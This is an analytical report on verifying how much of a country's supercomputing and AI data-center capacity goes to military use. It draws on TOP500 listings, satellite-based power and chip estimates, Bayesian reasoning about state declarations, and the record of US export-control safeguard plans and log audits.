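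The centers' civilian work is easier to document. One address the bureau gives for the Zhengzhou center is a room in a university's Institute of Drug Research. The Shenzhen center houses LineShine, which has been the world's fastest computer on the Linpack test since June 2026. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) quotes a local computing official who lists ocean science, engineering, drug discovery, brain research and inference with large AI models among LineShine's uses. According to 翁's *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, more than 220 applications have been adapted to the machine, and 22 have run on the whole machine at once.

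China's state media respond to the listings by pointing to this kind of work. Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) describes the American measures as an attempt to stifle China's progress through "exclusion and blockades". It adds that the centers have long let research institutions and companies worldwide use their machines for projects such as earthquake simulation and weather forecasting. Xinhua is the state news agency, so this is probably close to the official position.

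Both accounts could be true. A center could forecast storms for fifty weeks of the year and simulate warheads for two, and its list of scientific applications would still be accurate. To tell how a center is used, an outsider would need its job records, or at least each class of customer's share of machine time, and neither government appears to have published such data. The United States may have good intelligence on this, but other states have to decide how far to trust a one-sentence allegation from China's main rival.

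The same doubt would arise about Livermore if it had a single machine and no published user rules. Livermore removes much of that doubt by stating which machine is classified. This does little harm to the United States because it is already public knowledge that Livermore designs nuclear weapons. A center publicly known as civilian would risk more by making such a statement, including the loss of foreign research partners and access to imported parts.

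### What the TOP500 discloses

The TOP500 is the nearest thing to an international register of supercomputers. It began in 1993 and appears every June and November. Owners take part voluntarily by running the Linpack test and submitting the result. An entry gives the site, country, manufacturer, processor, number of cores and speed, and often the power draw. LineShine's entry, for example, shows 13,789,440 cores, 2,198 petaflops and 42.2 megawatts. The entry for Eagle, a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, has no power figure.

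A rival can learn from the ranking that a machine exists, who runs it, how fast it is and usually how much electricity it needs, which is most of what a declaration of capacity would contain. The ranking doesn't list who uses the machine or how many hours each user gets. El Capitan and Tuolumne share the site entry "DOE/NNSA/LLNL", which shows that both belong to the nuclear weapons agency, but not that only one of them is closed to people without a security clearance.

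Which machine is faster also depends on the test. LineShine is about 21 percent faster than El Capitan on Linpack. But on HPL-MxP, which allows the less precise numbers common in AI, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops and LineShine 7.92, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). A rival interested in AI should therefore probably put El Capitan first.

Sources disagree about whether LineShine has dedicated hardware for low-precision arithmetic. TOP500 takes the low HPL-MxP score as a sign that the machine, which runs on ordinary processors without GPUs, has none. Xinhua reports that the designers built AI matrix units into the processors. Both may be partly right, if the units exist but add only modest speed or if the software doesn't yet use them well. Outsiders can't settle the question from a benchmark score, or from a declaration that describes LineShine's chips only as "CPUs".

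The ranking covers less and less of the hardware that matters for AI. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, even though new computers were not in short supply. AI data centers are taking much of the new hardware, and 翁 cites an estimate that five American cloud companies control about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. China Money Network's *China’s LineShine Surpasses El Capitan in Global Supercomputer Rankings* (2026), a summary of another outlet's story, says many AI systems at American companies and defense facilities are missing from the ranking because they are sensitive and their owners have no commercial incentive to submit them.

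### When a state stops submitting

Chinese machines led the TOP500 for much of the period from 2010 to 2017, but China then largely withdrew from the list. In June 2025, TOP500 reported that China had added no new machines for the second list in a row and that its total had dropped from 63 to 46. By November 2026, China had 18 machines on the list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

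These numbers fell mostly because old Chinese machines dropped off the list as the speed needed to qualify rose, while their replacements never appeared on it. The decline therefore doesn't show that Chinese supercomputing collapsed. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class systems, meaning machines capable of about an exaflop or more, but no longer took part in the list. The Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world’s fastest for first time* (2026) counted five exascale computers in the world and rightly called them the only "publicly verified" ones.

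A computer's absence from the ranking is poor evidence of military use. The Next Platform (2025) reports that China's national laboratories boycott the ranking, but so does the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Chinese owners may also have withheld entries to protect their suppliers from the American blacklist. An entry names the processor and the manufacturer, and the 2021 listings included chip designers as well as computing centers.

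LineShine fits that explanation fairly well. TOP500 names the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center as its builder, and the 2021 notice lists that name as an alias of the Shenzhen supercomputing center. The center had been blacklisted for five years when it submitted a result, and its machine uses Chinese processors, so it had less to lose from publicity than others might.

China's return was also selective. LineShine was "previously unlisted" when it entered in first place, and in November TOP500 (2026) noted that "No other big system from China was reported". A state can use a voluntary register to show a prestigious machine and keep the others secret. Rivals can therefore treat the register as a minimum for what a state has, but would be unwise to treat it as a total. A declaration would have the same weakness if states could choose what to include.

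### New AI systems at the American weapons laboratories

Los Alamos has ordered two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Mission will run only classified work, and Vision will be available for unclassified work. Both will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) expects their AI capabilities to be similar. That would be a much more even split than at Livermore, where the classified machine is almost nine times as fast as the open one. NNSA (2026) expects the two systems to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028.

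Declaring Mission as a defense machine and Vision as a science machine would not fully separate the two uses, because the laboratory's plans for Vision include national security and nuclear science projects. NVIDIA writes that Vision will let scientists test methods and train models "before moving into higher-consequence work", and describes a third machine, Veritas, for testing AI agents for the laboratory's larger systems. Mission and Vision share a platform, so a method that works on Vision should run on Mission with little change. A rival that counted only Mission would probably underestimate how much computing supports the weapons program, but counting both would treat biomedical research as weapons work.

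The laboratories are also bringing in commercial AI models. Under an agreement described in OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company worked with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado for researchers at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. By August 2025, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on the classified network. It still had the same 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each combining a processor with an accelerator, as when it was used for open science. A declaration of its hardware would have been the same before and after the model was installed, even though the model gave users new capabilities.

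At Livermore, a single commercial product serves both kinds of research. Washington Technology's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025) reports that the whole laboratory would have access to Anthropic's Claude model, for work in fields from nuclear deterrence to climate science. A declaration that the laboratory uses Claude would be accurate but would reveal very little about the weapons program unless it also gave the share of queries from weapons scientists.

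The name of a government program may not show whether a computing job is for civilian research or for a weapons agency either, because one program can include both. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI to speed up research. Horwath (2026) reports that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 of its projects, in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Under the same program, the weapons agency NNSA (2026) used AI and 3D printing to develop Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle.

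Some of this work is now moving off the laboratories' own computers. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, set up with Amazon, for Secret/Restricted Data, which includes information about nuclear weapon design. It is the first cloud with agency-wide approval to process such data, and it will host NNSA's first Genesis Mission workloads as well as simulation and engineering work. The announcement does not include the location or number of the servers. A declaration that covered every supercomputer at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia would miss whatever the weapons program runs in this cloud.

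## What can be inferred from a declared site's size

Suppose a state declares a large commercial data center that also does some defense work, and lists its location, power, chips, owner and classes of user. A rival with good satellites could find out some of this anyway. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls methods like satellite imaging national technical means, because they require the other state to grant little or no access. The most useful items in a declaration are the ones that are hard to learn through these methods.

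Epoch AI's database of AI data centers is the best public test of what outsiders can find out. Epoch builds it from satellite images, permits and company statements, and it covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Intelligence agencies can presumably find out more, but how much more isn't public.

### Location and owner

Epoch AI's analysts recognize a large AI data center by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably identify facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" by their speed.) A 10-megawatt facility needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look unusual on such a small building. A one-megawatt facility needs only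 chillers like those at hospitals and hotels, and a 100-kilowatt facility fits in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every larger site in its sample and missed every smaller one. An agency with sharper images might detect smaller sites.

A declared location adds little information about a gigawatt site but a good deal about a small one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts.

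Even large sites can go unnoticed, at least by the public. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, though the true share could plausibly be from 30 to 79 percent. Satellite imagery is also better for examining a known site than for finding a new one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that the buildings may be too generic to identify from scratch. Once analysts have an address, they can examine the site by satellite without further help.

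The owner's name is usually public in the United States, where permits often include it, but it may not be in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. A declaration could identify the owner, which would also help analysts guess the type of chip, since they have some idea of what each company has bought. But it would not show who uses the chips. At the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, SpaceXAI owns the chips but shares them with Anthropic and Cursor.

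### Power

To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI counts the cooling units in a satellite image and works out how much heat each can remove from its type, its size and the number of fans. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so cooling capacity is a fair guide to computing power:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Site power = IT power × peak PUE

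IT power is the power used by the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from anything else, such as lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's maximum power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes it is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from these estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

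Most estimates are rougher than that. When Epoch AI compared the model with other evidence, the results were 77 to 118 percent of the reference values, but it had tuned the model partly on the same data. A better guide is its finding that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For a site with 1,000 megawatts of IT power, about 80 percent of estimates would therefore fall between about 710 and 1,400 megawatts, and the rest would be further off.

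The biggest errors come from misreading the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. An Amazon campus of this kind in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest known site by power, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead uses regulatory filings and a rule of thumb that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished.

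Combining several sources works much better than relying on one. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. For Colossus 2, an outside estimate can be checked against the owner's figures. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reported in *xAI's Colossus 2* counting 119 chillers there in August 2025, which it took to mean about 200 megawatts of cooling and roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. SpaceX later disclosed about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts in a filing to investors, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The figures match closely, but the chip estimate may not have come from the chillers alone, since Elon Musk often posts about the site.

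Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could draw, but analysts need other signs that it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, where the signs were smears of color where fans were turning and water vapor above the cooling towers. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used a NASA satellite instrument to measure pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. They first detected a plume in December 2025 and inferred from its size over the following months that only some of the installed turbines were running. Their average emissions estimate for the period after February 2026 has an error of about 19 percent. The method worked because most of the turbines lacked pollution controls; the emissions they expected from the plant's permit would have been too small for the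 satellite to detect.

A truthful declaration of power would replace a wide range with one number, but it would have to specify what the number measures, because site power is typically 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power. The SpaceX filing used a third measure, "compute power", which Epoch AI's analysts had to interpret.

### From power to chips

The number of chips follows from a simple division:

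Chips = site power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers, networking and cooling

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the power per chip before cooling as 1,453 watts for an H100, 2,090 for a GB200 and about 871 for Amazon's Trainium2. These values are well above the chips' own power ratings because they include each chip's share of the surrounding processors, memory and network switches.

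The type of chip is the most useful technical detail a declaration could add, because satellite images don't show it and power alone is a poor guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle has about 10 percent more IT power than Colossus 2, but Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1,112,000 for Colossus 2. Huawei's Horinger site gets about 40 percent as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2. Any formula for converting power to compute also goes out of date quickly, because chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

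Even a declared number of chips can be ambiguous. Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module with two GPUs, but people in the industry often use it for a single GPU, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Published counts can also differ widely, as they do for Colossus 2. The batches in the SpaceX filing add up to at least 440,000 GPUs, and dividing the site's 946 megawatts of IT power by 2,090 watts per GPU gives about 453,000. Gauld and colleagues cite roughly 770,000. At that count, each chip would have 1.2 kilowatts, less than an H100 needs, so the higher figure probably includes planned chips or chips at another site.

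### The military share

Military compute is the site's total compute multiplied by the military share:

M = s × C, where s lies between 0 and 1

A rival can estimate a site's computing capacity (C) from outside, and a declaration can improve that estimate, but neither shows how the capacity is split between civilian and government use (s). If the state declares the site as mixed, s can't be exactly 0 or 1, but it could still be 0.001 or 0.999.

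Better satellite images won't show who is using a data center. A change of user at SpaceXAI's older site, in Memphis, wasn't visible from above, and neither was Sequoia's move to classified work. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all the compute at the Memphis site. Epoch AI's note on a satellite image from June 15 records no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels. In ordinary cases, identifying the user may be little more than a guess, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* labels Google DeepMind's use of that site "speculative".

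Estimates of how much compute the leading AI companies use run into the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), SpaceXAI used between 551,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence. The range for Google DeepMind was 1,008,000 to 2,549,000. SpaceXAI had large sites that analysts could examine one by one, whereas DeepMind shares a fleet with Google's other products and its cloud customers. The compute used by armed forces that rent from a commercial cloud is hard to estimate for the same reason, and also because they publish less than DeepMind does.

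It is tempting to use capacity reserved for government as a stand-in for s. Suppose G chips at a site are reserved for government, the armed forces use a fraction a of them, and they also use a fraction b of the remaining chips. Then

M = a × G + b × (C − G)

Military use of a site can be smaller or larger than the capacity reserved for government. For example, a site might have 500,000 chips, of which 10,000 are reserved. If civilian agencies use most of the reserved chips, and the armed forces use only 30 percent of them and no commercial chips, military use is 3,000 chips. If the armed forces use all the reserved chips and 2 percent of the commercial ones, military use is 19,800 chips. Similarly, military use of Amazon's data centers could be below or above the 1.3 gigawatts the company plans for the US government.

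An ordinary commercial region can also host defense work for another country's armed forces. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store data from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Leaked documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*. Microsoft's review found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services, as quoted in Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of the ministry.

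If the Dutch government had declared that data center beforehand, it would probably have listed the users as commercial, perhaps in good faith. The data would fit on fewer than 600 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, not counting backup copies, which is far too few to affect any estimate of the building's power.

### A small enclave in a gigawatt site

An example shows how much military work a large site could contain without anyone noticing. Take a site that draws 1,000 megawatts in total, and assume that each chip needs 2 kilowatts with everything included. The site holds 500,000 chips. A defense enclave with 2 percent of the power draws 20 megawatts, about two-thirds as much as El Capitan, and holds 10,000 chips. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the enclave performs

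10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

These round figures roughly describe H100s working with 16-bit numbers. As far as Epoch AI can tell, most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which chips handle about twice as fast. The table repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's values for three real chips at their 8-bit speeds. It keeps the assumed 40 percent and adds 20 percent to the power for cooling and other site overheads.

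| | Round figures | H100 | Trainium2 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, everything included | 2 kW | 1.74 kW | 1.05 kW | 2.51 kW |
| Peak FLOP per second per chip | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Chips in the site | 500,000 | 574,000 | 957,000 | 399,000 |
| Chips in the enclave | 10,000 | 11,500 | 19,100 | 8,000 |
| Enclave's FLOP in 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

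The GB200 enclave has the fewest chips but does the most computation, about four times what one would estimate from the round figures. A rival that knew only how many chips each enclave had would get their ranking by computation mostly wrong.

Even the lowest result is about twice the 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic used to train Claude 3 Opus, its top model of early 2024. The GB200 result is above 10²⁶ FLOP, which no known model reached until Grok-3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, 2 percent of one site with GB200s could train a model a little less than a year behind Grok 4 in scale. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments before a final run, so an enclave that had to run its own experiments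 would have less left for training the model.

Suppose a rival estimates the site's power from outside and is wrong by only 10 percent, which would be good by current standards. The error is 100 megawatts, five times the enclave's 20 megawatts. If the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, it could be 400 megawatts too high, or twenty times the enclave's power. Even a perfect measurement would not reveal the enclave, because the total already includes it. To find the enclave by subtraction, the rival would need to know the civilian load to within 2 percent of the site's power, and only the provider is likely to know it that precisely.

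The enclave might not need a large site around it either. Five megawatts of GB200s could perform the original 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Satellites reliably detect data centers only from 10 megawatts up, so a state that wanted to hide the work could also put it at an undeclared site.

### When a declaration is evidence

A declaration is evidence about military use only if states with heavy military use tend to declare different things from states with light use. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much a declaration should change the estimated probability of heavy military use.

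Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state uses its large sites heavily for military AI. States with heavy use would declare a site "mixed" 90 percent of the time, and states with light use would do so 80 percent of the time, because almost every big cloud has some government customers. The state declares the site mixed. The chance of heavy use is now

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 53 percent

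The rival has learned almost nothing from the word "mixed", because one kind of state writes it with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8, a ratio of only 1.125. If both kinds were equally likely to write it, the ratio would be 1 and the rival's estimate wouldn't change.

More declarations of the same sort may not help, because one ministry probably fills in all the forms under one rule. If so, the tenth form adds hardly anything to the first. If each declaration were independent evidence, a state declaring ten sites as mixed would raise the probability to about 76 percent.

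An entry of "civilian only" would be more informative under the same assumptions. Heavy users would write it 10 percent of the time and light users 20 percent, so it would lower the probability of heavy use from 50 to about 33 percent. This estimate also assumes that heavy users would not lie more often once they noticed that the entry reassures people.

A more specific entry could be more informative. Suppose a declaration included a box for sites where defense work takes more than a tenth of the chip-hours. Light users might tick it 5 percent of the time, perhaps because one of their sites is unusual, and heavy users only 30 percent of the time, because they would rather not admit it. If the probability of heavy use was 50 percent beforehand, a tick would raise it to about 86 percent, while an empty box would lower it only to about 42. An admission against a state's own interest is strong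 evidence even when such admissions are rare, but a denial is weak evidence because both kinds of state have a reason to make it. These percentages are invented, since nobody has a record of AI declarations from which to estimate real ones.

### What a declared size does support

A truthful declaration of a site's chips sets an upper bound on military compute there. For a gigawatt site with 500,000 chips, that bound is fifty times the size of the 2 percent enclave, so it is not very reassuring. The bound is more useful for a small site, because if a building has only 2,000 chips, a rival can plan for the military using all of them without much worry.

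The bound holds only for that site, and adding up the bounds for a country's declared sites gives a national bound only if the list is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave something like a million unaccounted for. The bound also goes out of date as chips improve. If performance per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, an operator that replaced all its chips after two years could run about 2.6 times as much compute on the same power. A declaration therefore needs to include a date and a chip type, and the state has to renew it.

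A declared size also gives rivals a baseline for detecting growth. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 went from 239 megawatts of IT power in October 2025 to 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June. Rivals can detect changes that large even with wide error bars, and a state that had declared 239 megawatts could expect questions. The baseline is much less useful for detecting growth in the military part, which can expand by taking over civilian machines. Even if the operator doubled a 20-megawatt military enclave with new construction, a gigawatt site would grow by only 2 percent.

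Finally, a declaration commits the state to a statement that others can later show to be false. Companies have already been caught out in this way over the size of their sites:

- Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt when it had about 350 megawatts of cooling, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.
- Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed the foundations still unfinished, though it allows that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".
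- At the older Colossus site, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15. It began removing the extra ones after public complaints. A foreign government would have needed a satellite for this, but satellites can count turbines too.

All three concern things that stand outdoors. The Israeli case is the nearest equivalent for how a site is used. Leaked documents and a newspaper report revealed it, and the company then carried out its own review. An employee would probably be more likely than satellite imagery to expose a state that misdescribes its users, and that might take years, if it happened at all.

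The risk also depends on how precise the entry is. One leaked billing record could disprove a state's declaration that defense takes 2 percent of a site's chip-hours, but almost any record, even one showing 60 percent, would be consistent with an entry of "mixed".

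## Telling military jobs from civilian ones

A state can declare what share of a site's chip-hours goes to defense only if someone can tell the site's military jobs from its civilian ones. The United States has tried to do this for supercomputers that American companies sold abroad, which is probably the longest practical trial so far. It is still very hard to tell what a job is for, even though cloud providers now keep much better records than the centers that ran those supercomputers did, and researchers can recognize some kinds of AI work from the electricity it uses.

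### What buyers of American supercomputers promised

An American company needs a license to export a very fast computer to certain countries. To get one, it may need the buyer to sign a security safeguard plan, a set of promises about who will use the machine and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a web page archived in 2008, gives the standard version. The buyer promises the following:

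- Uses: the machine will do only approved work. Nuclear explosives, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles and drones that could deliver them, and any national security work that the exporting government hasn't authorized are all banned.
- Authorized users: security staff at the site decide who is acceptable, supervise new accounts and change passwords at unpredictable times.
- Usage logs: software records who uses the machine, and the site keeps the records for at least two years.
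- Monitoring: staff watch the computer's security around the clock.
- Program inspection: staff examine any program as necessary and remove it if it breaks the license conditions.
- Remote users: nobody may run programs from another location without American permission.
- Visits: American officials may come on short notice to analyze the software, read the logs and check the users.

The buyer also promises not to move or upgrade the machine without permission.

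Most of these duties fall to staff at the computer center, so a dishonest buyer would be monitoring itself. The government could ask for more than this. *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of a House select committee's report on China, mentions that up to 36 conditions were possible in the 1990s, including daily inspection of logs and a quarterly audit by an independent consultant. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance*, from 2004, about 90 percent of licenses for the countries concerned came with the standard plan. Military buyers and universities would usually also need their own government to certify the plan, and each remote site might have to sign separately.

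The rule for remote users covers people who can create, load or execute a program, but not those who only enter data into an approved program, such as bank staff recording transactions. An officer who types questions into an approved AI model would probably fall into the second group, so the rule wouldn't apply.

Under the August 2026 text of the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a company must still submit a signed plan to send a high-performance computer to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or any country in "Computer Tier 3", a group that in the 1990s included China, India and Russia. The regulation refers applicants to a sample on the bureau's website instead of listing the conditions, so the bureau could presumably change the rules on logs or remote users without amending the regulation. Under newer paragraphs on AI chips in the same supplement, exporters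 must provide a purchase order and the total processing power, both of which describe capacity.

### Weather computers in China and India

Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM specialist in weather software, described to The Next Platform how the log-reading worked. IBM had sold several supercomputers to the China Meteorological Administration, and the US government required an American citizen to check the logs. Whenever a program ran, the log recorded its name and how long it took, among other things. Every three months Christidis sorted the entries by user and application and wrote a report, which IBM's Washington office passed to the government. He never found anything suspicious. Officials from the US embassy, and occasionally the Defense Department, also came to ask what the machines were doing.

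The program names alone did not help Christidis much, since, as he pointed out, nobody would name a file after a nuclear explosion. He had to know what the programs did. This was about as easy as it could be at a weather service, which runs a fairly small set of well-known programs day after day, and Christidis had tuned them himself. A strange program that took up half the machine for a night would probably have stood out there, but it might not have at a general research center, where hundreds of people write their own code.

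The clean record is weak evidence about Chinese weapons work. Christidis worked for the company that sold the machines, and The Next Platform points out that China would be unlikely to choose an American computer for classified jobs.

In India, rules on who could use an American Cray supercomputer seem to have stopped some military work at least once. The weather service had bought the machine to track monsoons. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites a Times of India report that the weather center turned away engineers who needed "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray's officials pointed to the story as proof that the safeguards worked, but they hoped to sell more machines. The engineers had also asked openly, which someone with a secret program would be less likely to do.

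A second sale failed because of the same safeguards. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and American officials then argued for two years about how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons or missiles. India withdrew in December 1992. By then it had spent a similar sum on its own computer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and that India could use it in its nuclear program without restrictions.

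Gary Milhollin, who ran a group that campaigned against such exports, thought the policy had succeeded because India had to do the work itself. That view is reasonable if the aim was delay, but the policy backfired if the aim was to know what India computed. GAO noted in *Export Controls* (1998) that India would not even let American energy officials test the Param's performance.

### Machines that reached weapons institutes

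In early 1997, Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy announced that it had acquired five American supercomputers, four from Silicon Graphics and one from IBM, to help maintain its nuclear weapons. Diamond reports in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* that the weapons laboratories had obtained them by claiming they were for modeling soil and water pollution. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to illegal sales to one of the laboratories, Arzamas-16, and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

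The fastest of the computers was rated at 10,000 MTOPS, or 10 billion theoretical operations a second. An H100 performs around 100,000 times as many, so a weapons institute today could get the same computing power from a tiny fraction of one rented chip.

In December 1996, a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a civilian scientific institute in China. Before delivery, the computer was resold to an institute in Changsha, which the reseller described as educational. According to the House committee, China's trade ministry first denied any military connection, then said the real buyer was Yuanwang, a company reportedly part of the state commission for defense industry. The ministry also said that the Changsha institute did not exist. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

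The Russian laboratories lied about what the machines were for, and the Chinese sale hid who the buyer was. Once the machines had arrived, the users probably had no need to disguise their programs. The safeguard plan came with a license, but under the 1996 rules a civilian in Russia or China could buy a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. So most of these computers probably had no safeguard plan and nobody reading their logs.

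Even where there was a plan, the government did little to enforce it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that Commerce Department officials said they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered all this the exporter's job. American officials visited some computers after delivery, but only to confirm that the machines were there. Experts from the Energy Department's laboratories said that users could easily conceal what they were doing with a computer, and that the visiting officials were not trained to detect this. Specialists could check by examining a machine's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive.

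Some governments also limited the visits. Britain, France and Germany carried out the checks themselves and sent the results to the US government. China refused visits until June 1998. The House committee reports that China then treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that its own ministry do the checks, and ruled out any check more than six months after a machine arrived. By mid-November, the two countries had completed one check.

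According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), American companies exported 390 high-performance computers to the countries of concern in fiscal year 1998, and the Commerce Department checked 104 of them. It called every result favorable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its license. But another check, not yet complete when GAO reported, had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. Nearly two-thirds of the 286 unchecked exports were to China.

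A careful log reader could probably have caught an unauthorized user, an unfamiliar program or a machine that was much busier than its declared work required. The Indian refusal suggests that the rules could also deter people who asked permission. Disguised work would have been much harder to catch, because engineers use similar fluid-dynamics programs for airliners and missiles, and a log with only the program's name and running time would look the same for both. The logs also covered only the exported machine, not the Param or Chinese-built computers such as those at the centers the United States later blacklisted.

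### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider has a large advantage over Christidis because it owns the machines and measures their use for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how providers could help regulate AI, draws partly on interviews with six companies to describe what providers collect. The table adds what each kind of record could show about defense work.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it could show about defense work |
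|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details, login addresses | Yes, but a customer can falsify much of it | Which accounts belong to a defense ministry |
| Type of machines and hours of use | Yes, and a customer can hardly alter it | Chip-hours for each known defense account |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Whether a large job looks like training or inference |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers | The same, in more detail |
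| Code, data and model settings | No, by design | What the job does, and perhaps why |

The first two rows are enough to roughly answer the question in a declaration. If a provider knows which accounts are military, it can add up their chip-hours and divide by the site's total. It can do this without reading anyone's data, but it would need permission to publish the result.

A cloud provider's bills understate military use if the armed forces buy through another company. GAO found the same problem in the 1990s, when one computer company reported "resale" as the end use of several machines. Suppose an AI company today rents 100,000 accelerators and uses 3 percent of their time to answer questions from a defense agency. The agency is in effect using 3,000 accelerators, but the cloud provider's bill names only the AI company. An auditor would need both companies' records to find the military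 share.

Encryption limits what the provider can learn from stored files. In the simplest arrangement, the provider encrypts a customer's data and keeps the key, so it could read the data even if its contract forbids this. A more cautious customer keeps the key on its own equipment, so the provider can't read the files it stores. The provider can still see how large the files are, when they change, where they are stored and which account pays for them.

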